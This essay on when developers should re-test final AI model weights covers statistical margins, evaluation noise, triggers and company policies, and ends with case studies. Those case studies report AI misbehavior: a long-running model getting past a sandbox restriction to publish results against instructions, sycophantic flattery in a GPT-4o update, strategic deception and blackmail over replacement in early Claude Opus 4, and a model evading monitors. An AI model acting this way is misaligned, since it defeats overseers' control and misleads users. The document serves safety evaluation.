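- **Use more items.** For all ten tests to pass an unchanged model 90% of the time, each must pass it 99% of the time. In the hacking example, that takes about 1,100 items per test instead of 620. In the simulation, raising the number of items per slice to 2,048 let the safe update through almost every time, even with 32 slices.
- **Pool the tests.** Ten tests of 400 items make one test of 4,000, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. An unchanged model would then pass easily.
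- **Add a second stage.** If the model fails a test, the developer repeats that test with new items. Two chances to pass would nearly double the rate of false passes, so each stage has to use a stricter 2.5% limit. That takes about 760 items per test, but only about one test in ten needs the second set. All ten then pass an unchanged model about 90% of the time, with roughly 8,300 items in total instead of 11,000.

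The developer has to plan the second stage before it sees any results. If it keeps testing until something passes, the 5% limit no longer holds. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a search through 100 candidate models that were all slightly over the limit. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale if a developer re-tests one release candidate after another, or adjusts a model that has failed and runs the same items again.

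Small changes can also add up. If each new snapshot is allowed to score up to 5 points higher than the last, four updates could add 20 points without any of them failing. Comparing every snapshot with the one that was fully evaluated prevents this.

### How an average can hide a local change

Pooling works well when late training affects every test in a similar way, but it can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. If the final weights gain 20 points on one test and nothing on the other nine, the average rises by 2 points. The upper bound on that rise is about 3 points, so the model still passes a check with a 5-point margin.

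Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found this pattern in a real model. After training on harmful medical advice, the model became more willing to seek resources and power for itself. In a preliminary run, its score for declining such opportunities fell by about 18 points, while its overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change. The 18-point estimate came from few questions, but the score still fell by 12 points in a later experiment with new questions.

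For this reason, Kübler and colleagues combine several tests in different ways. One method pools every item, and another uses the test with the strongest evidence of decline. For a Llama model with 8-bit weights, the drop in the pooled score was not unusual, since one that large would occur by chance 21% of the time. The figure for the worst test was 1.4%, even after allowing for the number of tests. These methods can detect a decline but can't certify that there is none. A developer could still use the same idea by setting a tight margin for the pooled score and a wider one for each dangerous skill.

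### Asking each question more than once

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from using one set of questions instead of another. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions can reduce data noise.

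Running the suite twice on the reference snapshot, as suggested earlier, also measures the prediction noise. Suppose 12% of the hacking tasks change between success and failure from one run to the next. That accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.18 variance in the example. The other 0.06 comes from real differences between the snapshots on particular tasks. If each snapshot attempts every task k times, the variance becomes:

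0.06 + 0.12 / k

With five attempts per task it falls to 0.084, and the test needs about 290 tasks instead of 620. That takes about 1,440 attempts per snapshot, more than twice as many as before, so new tasks are better when they are available. Repetition is most useful when experts have written only a few hundred questions. The sample suite described earlier asks each of the 322 virology questions four times. If the noise were the same as in this example, the repetition would lower the smallest rise the suite could reliably rule out from about 7 points to 5.

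Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the total noise when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should help even more with two snapshots from the same training run, since they tend to get the same questions wrong.

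Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Wang notes that lowering it can change the average score as well as the spread. The developer would then have a more precise measurement of a model that behaves differently from the one users get.

### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far treat every question as independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory protocols. If late training teaches a model about one protocol, its answers to all three questions on that protocol may change together.

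Suppose the 400 hacking tasks come from 100 programs, four from each. If results within a program have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.9 points, and the upper bound from 6.5 to 7.8. Ruling out a 5-point rise would then take about 1,200 tasks.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group, so the developer should average each question's answers before calculating the standard error. With five answers to each of 400 questions, this gives 400 observations rather than 2,000. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, standard errors that allow for such repetition can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report.

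When the groups differ in size, resampling is easier than a formula. Kaplan had another model write six versions of most questions, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their versions, 10,000 times. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an automatic system for training and releasing models. The system likewise counts a family of related items once when it tests for improvement, and it limits the drop on older tests to 5 points. As written, this limit applies to the observed score, not to a confidence bound. In a simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, a similar rule accepted about 40% of updates that were just over the limit.

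### Noise from the test setup

Results can change from run to run even with the temperature at zero, which should remove the randomness. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of items changed between right and wrong. Changing the software, the number of chips or the type of chip raised this to 2.4–2.8%. The overall score barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out.

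A more serious problem is a setup that shifts all the scores in the same direction. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A shift like that could explain the entire rise in the hacking example. The standard error doesn't include it, and adding items would not remove it. The developer should therefore run both snapshots side by side on the same machines, with the tasks in mixed order, instead of comparing new results with scores from three weeks ago.

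Kaplan also checked the whole procedure by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 model versions, which matches the expected 5%. A developer that gets false alarms much more often than this has underestimated its noise.

The testing software can also change scores. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the software used to test V-JEPA 2, a video model, while keeping the weights fixed. After one change, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% even though the model got fewer tests right (226, down from 228), because the new version produced more inconclusive results and the accuracy figure excluded them. A re-test needs a rule for crashed or unfinished tasks, and should report how many each snapshot had.

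Some settings can hide a change almost completely. Kaplan trained a model on medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, its score for declining power and resources was about 1 point below that of a model trained only on good answers. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. If users can turn reasoning off, the suite has to test the model both ways.

### Looking at the items that flipped

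In the hacking example, 72 tasks flipped between success and failure, but the score changed by only 12 tasks. Two snapshots could have identical scores and still differ on many individual tasks. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, found a similar pattern when converting an image classifier to a number format that uses fewer computing resources. Accuracy changed by 0.15 points, because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones.

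A large number of flips doesn't prove that the weights have changed, though. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18, although nobody had altered the model. The developer therefore needs to know the flip rate between two runs of the reference snapshot. If that rate is 12%, noise alone would flip about 48 of the 400 hacking tasks. The other 24 or so flips suggest that late training did change something, even if the average hardly moved.

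Someone should then read the 42 tasks that only the final weights solved. If they cover many different skills, the gain is probably a mixture of noise and slight general improvement. If 20 of them involve the same method of attack, the model may have learned that method. Running those tasks several more times on both snapshots would help settle the question. However, the developer shouldn't include the new results in the overall score, because it chose to re-run only tasks that the final weights alone had solved, and some of those differences were due to luck.

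Flips can also help identify which items are worth running. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on about 12,000 questions with some added randomness, and 5,604 of them never flipped. Dropping these nearly halved the test but kept more than 85% of the flips caused by two methods of compressing the model. Rane similarly found that testing on the 200 images where the original classifier was least certain detected every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of decisions.

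These shortcuts suit small numerical changes better than late training. A rounding error may change whether a model solves a borderline task, but further training can teach it to solve tasks it had always failed. Dropping tasks also changes what the margin means. A net gain of 20 tasks is 5 percentage points on a 400-task test but 10 on a 200-task version, so a developer that halves the test this way has to double the margin to keep the same standard.

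### What "within the distribution" should mean

The human trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an earlier snapshot. Anthropic wrote that the final weights' automated scores "fell within the distribution" of that snapshot's scores. This phrase could describe several checks, and the answer in the hacking example depends on which one Anthropic meant.

It might mean the range of scores the earlier snapshot gets when it repeats the same test. With 12% of tasks flipping between runs, about 95% of its scores would fall between 59.6% and 64.4%. The final weights scored 65%, just above that range.

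"Within the distribution" might instead mean within the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the earlier score, which also allows for the choice of tasks. That interval runs from 57.2% to 66.8%, so it includes 65%. But it widens as the number of tasks falls. With 50 tasks it would run from about 49% to 75%, and a model that had gained 12 points would still be "within the distribution".

Neither check limits how much the model could have improved. The non-inferiority test does limit this, and the final weights in the example fail it. The card also reports that the scores on all the automated evaluations fell within the distribution. If each range were just wide enough to include an unchanged model 95% of the time, an unchanged model would pass all of ten independent tests only 60% of the time. Passing every test may mean that the snapshots were very similar or that the ranges were wide.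 Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic doesn't give the ranges or the number of runs behind them.

Anthropic generally ran every evaluation on every snapshot, so it probably had most of the data needed for a stronger statement. Such a statement, for an invented test, might be: "On 620 virology questions, the final weights scored 0.4 points higher than the snapshot used in the human trial. The 95% upper bound on the increase is 3.2 points, below the 5-point margin we set before testing."

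## When to repeat the full evaluation

Comparing the two snapshots shows a developer how much the scores may have changed, and triggers set in advance determine what to do about it. When a trigger is met, the developer repeats the full evaluation unless a smaller check resolves the concern or the developer addresses the risk in another way. The most obvious triggers are based on test scores, but a developer also needs triggers for changes in how it built the model and for strange behavior that people notice while using it.

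### What each kind of trigger catches

A score trigger trips when a result crosses either the margin or an indicative threshold, which is a fixed score that the developer has chosen as a sign of dangerous ability. Having both makes sense because a model that starts just below the threshold can cross it with a rise of only 3 points. Score triggers are quick to check and leave little room for argument, but they cover only the abilities that the short suite tests.

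A change trigger depends on what the developer did to the model, so it can take effect before anyone runs a test. New training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, are the best reason to have one. If a developer adds environments in which the model negotiates deals by email, the model might get better at misleading people, and a suite of hacking and virology tests wouldn't detect that. New training data can cause the same problem. Extra computing power matters too, since a final training phase that ran for three weeks instead of one has probably changed the model more than planned.

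New tools can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry it out once it can use a computer. Quantization usually reduces a model's ability slightly, but it can also weaken refusals. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, produces entirely new weights. The smaller model is usually less capable, but it may learn the larger one's skills without its refusals.

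Other problems appear only when people use the model or read records of its actions. In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the behavior of an early Claude Mythos Preview before giving its staff wide access. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported rare cases in which its models did things they were clearly not allowed to do, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide it. It also discovered oversights late in its evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A margin does not protect against such mistakes, because the scores themselves may be wrong.

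These surprises call for a trigger based on judgment, but "tell someone if you're worried" is too weak a rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a firmer one for training and testing. Automated monitors look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A developer could use the same design for a release, with a longer deadline. Anyone who saw unexplained dangerous behavior would report it to a named person, and the release would stop unless that person could explain it within, say, two days.

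### Deriving a margin

In the invented hacking test from the last section, the reference snapshot solved 62% of the tasks. Suppose the indicative threshold is 75%. Late training can't safely use up the whole gap of 13 points, because the score will also rise after the release as users find better prompts and build better tools. The developer therefore sets part of the gap aside:

margin = indicative threshold − reference score − reserve for better elicitation

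margin = 75 − 62 − 8 = 5 points

In this example, the developer reserved 8 points because that was the largest increase it had seen in its last three models. It re-tested each a year after release, using the best tools available by then, and found that their scores had risen by 4, 6 and 8 points.

The final weights failed this test because their true rise could plausibly have been as large as 6.5 points. With another 8 points from better elicitation, the released model could reach 76.5%, which is above the threshold.

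The formula gives odd results at the extremes. If the reference snapshot had scored 20%, the margin would be 47 points, and the model could double its score without triggering a full evaluation. A jump that large would suggest that the two snapshots differ substantially, so human studies on the earlier one would be weak evidence about the later one. The developer should cap the margin at the largest change it expects from ordinary late training, perhaps 10 points. If the reference snapshot had scored 68%, the margin would be −1. The developer should then treat the model as having already reached the threshold, since no re-test result could show otherwise.

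Small positive margins are also a problem because they require much larger tests. With a reserve of 11 points instead of 8, the margin would fall to 2, and the test would need about 3,900 tasks instead of 620 to pass an unchanged model reliably. Few developers have that many good hacking tasks. A developer that discovers this shortfall before late training begins should book the experts for the final weights or prepare stronger safeguards.

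For refusals, the developer calculates the margin from the reference snapshot's score and the lowest score at which its safeguards still work. If the safeguards depend on the model resisting 95% of a set of jailbreaks, the snapshot resists 98%, and the developer reserves 1 point for attacks that people invent later, the margin is a fall of 2 points. Rare behaviors need a ratio instead, and a doubling might be sensible. If a model deceives users in 0.5% of conversations instead of 0.05%, the rate has risen by less than half a point, but the model deceives ten times as many people.

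These calculations depend on the threshold, which developers choose partly by judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. Crossing 75% is therefore a reason to investigate, and the experts may decide that the model is still below the real danger level.

### Small rises that add up

A developer that updates a model every month might compare each version with the one before. In the table below, five updates each raise the hacking score by 4 points. The scores contain no noise, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

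| Version | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference snapshot | 62 | | |
| First update | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| Second update | 70 | 4 | 8 |
| Third update | 74 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth update | 78 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth update | 82 | 4 | 20 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, all five updates pass a 5-point margin, although the last is 7 points past the threshold. If the developer compares each update with the reference snapshot instead, the second update fails.

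The developer can't then repeat the full evaluation on the second update and allow another 5 points, because the new reference score is 70 and the margin is 75 − 70 − 8 = −3. Either the experts conclude that the model has effectively reached the capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards, or they find that the 75% threshold was too cautious, in which case they should set a new one, probably on a harder test, before the next update.

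Changes in training add up in the same way. Five updates that each add 4% of the reference run's computing power add 20% in total, so the limit on extra training should also count from the last full evaluation. The reserve can run out even if the developer never changes the weights. If new tools raise the reference snapshot's score by 8 points within four months, later improvements will reduce the reserve left for training. The developer has to keep the reference snapshot usable so that it can be re-run whenever the tools or the test change.

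### What company policies and laws require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a feature that companies' policies share. The policies differ a good deal in how they treat updated models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI gives several examples:

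- every frontier model it plans to release;
- any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, including major agents used only inside the company;
- significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning;
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The last example fits most late changes. According to a footnote, when OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model below its High threshold, the resulting variant ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its ability has increased significantly. This saves a lot of work on minor variants. But the exemption is circular if nobody tests the variant, because OpenAI can't discover an unexpected increase without looking for one. A short re-test would provide that evidence. The exemption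 also applies only when the original model was below High, so it doesn't cover variants of GPT-5.5 Instant or Astra, which OpenAI has rated High and Critical for hacking, respectively.

OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to explain how the company complies with new laws, comes closer to describing a confirmatory re-test. It provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The results can lead to new safeguards or a revised report. However, OpenAI does not commit to running these evaluations, writing only that it "may from time to time" do so.

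The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory must reassess a model's risks and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined", for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before it releases the changed model.

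The Code also has a six-month cycle for a company's most capable models. OpenAI lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's test. The first exception rightly measures changes from the last report rather than the last release. The second could apply often at a company that releases models every few weeks, though each new model needs its own report.

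California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The strength of the rule therefore depends heavily on each company's definition.

Anthropic used to have the most concrete rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at their discretion. Both limits counted from the last comprehensive assessment,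 which guarded against gradual drift. The rule's weakness was that late training could make a model much better at one dangerous skill without coming near a fourfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis. The rule sets no numerical threshold and does not specify which tests to repeat. Anthropic applied it to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps the Risk Reports.

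Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its early-warning tests far enough below each dangerous capability level that a model should not reach that level before the next round of testing. The margin above leaves room for unmeasured progress in the same way. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking. The company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but began preparing safeguards because a later version might. The first version of the framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind later dropped those figures and promised to test "regularly".

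| Rule | When it applies to an update | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Unexpectedly significant increase in capability | Run automated tests, then slower ones if its safety group asks | In use since April 2025; OpenAI promised changes in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's former policy | Fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements | Repeat the comprehensive assessment | Replaced in February 2026 |
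| Anthropic's current policy | Significantly more capable than models in the last Risk Report | Publish how the risk has changed | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Score passes an alert threshold | Follow a response plan | September 2025 version |
| EU Code of Practice | Case for accepting the risks materially undermined | Reassess the risks and update the report | In force for companies that signed |
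| California's law | Model substantially modified | Publish a transparency report | In force since January 2026 |

None of the rules in the table sets a numerical margin for the difference between a late snapshot and the final weights. Under most of them, a developer can decide for itself, after seeing the scores, whether a change was significant.

### Responding to a tripped trigger

The best response is usually the one that settles the question with the least work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the test results and can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or order slower tests. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further action targeted and to cause as little disruption as it safely can.

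If a model failed only because the test was noisy, the developer should run more items. Suppose the developer of the hacking model had planned a second stage with 1,200 new tasks, and it shows a rise of 2 points with a standard error of 1.2. Under the stricter 2.5% limit for a second attempt, the upper bound is 2 + 1.96 × 1.2, or about 4.4 points, so the model passes.

When a score increase in one subject looks real, specialists in that subject should examine the final weights. They can begin with the tasks that only the new snapshot solved, then try to extend what it did. Ideally they work with both snapshots without knowing which is which, so that the failed test doesn't influence their ratings. Two days of this won't match the original study, but it may show whether the model has learned a dangerous method or just makes fewer mistakes with its tools.

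The developer should repeat the full evaluation when several subjects change at once, or when it has changed the training in a way that none of its quick tests covers. The final weights then become the new reference snapshot. If the experts find a problem and the developer fixes it, the repaired weights also need a re-test.

A developer that can't wait for a repeat evaluation can release the tested snapshot instead. The earlier findings apply to it directly, and customers lose only the last few weeks of improvement. This works only if the developer kept those weights and the experts approved them for release. Sometimes the later training was meant to fix a fault the experts had found, such as weak refusals, and releasing the snapshot would bring that fault back.

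Delay is the obvious choice when the model's behavior is at fault and nobody knows how to fix it quickly. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than the model before it, but those good results did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

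The other way to avoid waiting is to strengthen the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with its next level of protection as a "precautionary, provisional action". Before the release, Anthropic re-ran its biology prompts with the new safeguards on, and the safeguards blocked every harmful response. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard.

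OpenAI followed the same reasoning with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level for hacking. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and kept many research jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days developing the model under weaker protection.

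A disputed re-test can matter much less if the model already has the safeguards for a higher level, since a few extra points on a biology test may not change the decision. Anthropic now gives less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are in place. Adding safeguards early works best against misuse, because a filter can block a dangerous request whoever sends it. It is less convincing for a model that deceives its own users. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehavior but found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when testers pushed it to. Holding back GPT-6.1 was probably safer than relying on more monitoring.

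### Who decides, and why the rule comes first

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without it. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The group makes the final decision on whether OpenAI's policy covers a model in unclear cases, which include many late updates.

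One Anthropic team tested Claude Opus 4 and wrote a report, and a second team criticised the report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic also shared its compiled scores with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Under the 2026 policy, the officer decides how a new model affects the latest Risk Report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. An independent reviewer examines the report if Anthropic has heavily redacted it and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar.

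In both companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the launch. That may be unavoidable, since someone has to weigh all the considerations. But this overlap makes it important to decide, before anyone sees the results, what will trigger a repeat of the full evaluation.

The hacking example shows how easily a reasonable person could get around a failed test. The upper bound was 6.5 points, above the margin of 5. Someone might argue that 8 points is too much to reserve for better elicitation, since the average gain of the last three models was only 6. With a reserve of 6, the margin becomes 75 − 62 − 6 = 7, and the model passes. Choosing the average would have been defensible before the test, but after a failure nobody can tell whether it was chosen on its merits or to keep the launch date.

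The developer should therefore write down the tests, margins, triggers and responses before the final training phase, and give a dated copy to someone outside the launch team. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a document would be a good place for the triggers, because the company would write it before the training whose effects the re-test measures.

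If a grader breaks or a test turns out to contain leaked answers, the developer can correct the mistake, provided it applies the correction to both snapshots and records the original result beside the new one. The chief executive can still choose to release a model that failed a valid test, but the written reasons should go to the board before the launch so that the company can't present the override as a pass.

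False alarms are the strongest argument for loose triggers. Suppose a full evaluation takes 20 working days and an unchanged model has a 10% chance of failing the short suite. If every failure leads straight to the full evaluation, the delay averages two days per unchanged model, but it falls entirely on about one launch in ten, which slips needlessly by a month. After one or two such delays, managers will want wider margins.

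A planned second stage avoids most of this delay. If it takes one day and clears 90% of the unchanged models that failed, only one in a hundred unchanged models goes on to the full evaluation, and the average delay drops to 0.3 days. The developer can then use strict margins. Judgment triggers are harder to tune because nobody can calculate their error rate in advance. The developer can at least log every report and its outcome. After a year, it can use the log to check whether staff are raising too many alarms or have stopped raising them.

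### A decision table

The figures in this table suit the invented hacking model. Other developers would have to derive their own from their thresholds, their past models and the time their experts need. If several rows apply, the developer follows the strictest.

| What the developer finds | First response | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is within its margin, allowing for noise, and no other trigger has tripped | Release the final weights and publish the margins and results | |
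| The observed rise is under 5 points, but the upper bound is over 5 | Run the planned second set of items | Ask specialists in that subject to test the final weights |
| The observed rise in one dangerous skill is over 5 points | Ask specialists to test that skill on both snapshots | Repeat the full evaluation for that subject, or release the tested snapshot |
| Several dangerous skills rise by more than their margins | Repeat the full evaluation | Release the tested snapshot |
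| A score crosses its indicative threshold | Apply the safeguards for the higher level and begin slower tests | Keep those safeguards until the tests rule out the higher level |
| Resistance to jailbreaks falls by more than 2 points, or the rate of deception doubles | Read the failures and check the grader | Release the tested snapshot, or delay, retrain and re-test |
| Training since the last full evaluation used over 10% more computing power than planned, or new data or environments | Add tests for the skills that the new training rewards | Repeat the full evaluation if no good test exists |
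| The product gives the same weights new tools | Run the capability tests on both snapshots with the new tools | Repeat the expert tests with the tools, or launch without them |
| The developer quantizes the final weights | Run the short suite at the new precision | Release at the original precision |
| The developer distills a smaller model | Run all the automated tests, beginning with refusals | Treat it as a new model if it beats the original on any dangerous skill |
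| Staff or monitors report dangerous behavior that nobody can explain within two days | Stop the release and search the records for similar cases | Repeat the full evaluation of that behavior on the final weights |
| Six months have passed since the full evaluation, or better tools have used up the 8-point reserve | Re-run the reference snapshot with the best current tools | Repeat the full evaluation on the newest version |

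## What short suites have missed

A developer can follow every row of that table and still release a model with a serious fault, if none of its tests covers the fault and nobody acts on the warning signs. This happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. For the update, OpenAI combined several changes to post-training, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second, adds that the combined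 changes probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Besides praising people, the new model endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the model wrote affirmations about hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI had run its usual checks before the launch. Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some in-house experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that might have confirmed this. It weighed their unease against the good results and released the model.

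The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If a model learns to flatter people into giving higher ratings, an experiment that counts ratings will show an improvement. In any re-test, a score that late training directly rewarded is weak evidence that the training did no harm.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

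A sycophancy test would easily have fit in a short suite. For Claude Opus 4, released a month later, Anthropic had an auditing model state a controversial view, ask for Claude's opinion, then rewind the conversation and state the opposite view. A model that agrees both times is telling users what they want to hear. At the rate of disagreement in the earlier hacking example, about 155 such pairs would be enough to rule out a 10-point rise. OpenAI could have found the gap without foreseeing this failure by checking which test covered each rule in its published guidelines, which already discouraged sycophancy.

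### A model that worked for days

OpenAI's next well-documented miss came from a new kind of use, in which a model works alone for very long periods. In 2026 the company built an internal model that could do this, and the model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's existing tests suited shorter tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what staff saw during limited, monitored use inside the company.

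In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark came with instructions to publish them. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction in its test environment that was supposed to prevent publication, then published the results. Earlier models had given up, so the new model would probably have looked just as safe in a half-hour test. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. OpenAI noted that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result.

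OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained this model to do better. A new monitor reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. A re-test should probably grade what the model attempted as well as what happened.

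A six-hour suite cannot fit a task that lasts days, but it can start near the end of one. The developer saves records of long sessions and has both snapshots continue from them. Each record begins with an instruction and ends at an obstacle the model does not have permission to remove. A grader checks whether the model stops or asks for help. Each record needs several runs. The method's weakness is that another model or snapshot wrote the earlier steps, and the new one might have gone wrong in a different place.

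### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

An outside test of Claude Opus 4 found a serious problem before the release, but it was hard to know whether the finding still held. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage. Apollo reported more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and the snapshot sometimes kept lying when asked follow-up questions. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable of catastrophic harm, but advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

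Anthropic had seen much the same behavior and thought it had found most of the cause. The snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily, and most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told it to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes. In one of its own tests, a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the final model complied about as rarely as older Claude models.

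Anthropic then released the final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. Based on similar scenarios from its own automated audits, Anthropic judged that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. This is plausible, and the sham-medicine result supports it. But Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot's obedience, and only repeating the tests could show how much of the behavior not explained by obedience remained in the final model. The final model also resorted to blackmail more often than earlier Claude models in a contrived scenario where it learned that it would soon be replaced. It did so in 84% of runs where the replacement shared its values.

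The missing test was a rerun of Apollo's own scenarios on the final weights. Running each scenario with both an extreme prompt and an ordinary one would also have shown whether the model was obeying the prompt or had a more general tendency to deceive. Software could have caught the missing dataset before training began by comparing the list of training data with the previous model's list.

### Narrow training with broad effects

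The GPT-4o update shows that a small change to rewards can alter a model's whole manner. Research on "emergent misalignment" shows that narrow training can have even broader effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. One interpretation is that the model learns to play a bad character and keeps playing it in other contexts.

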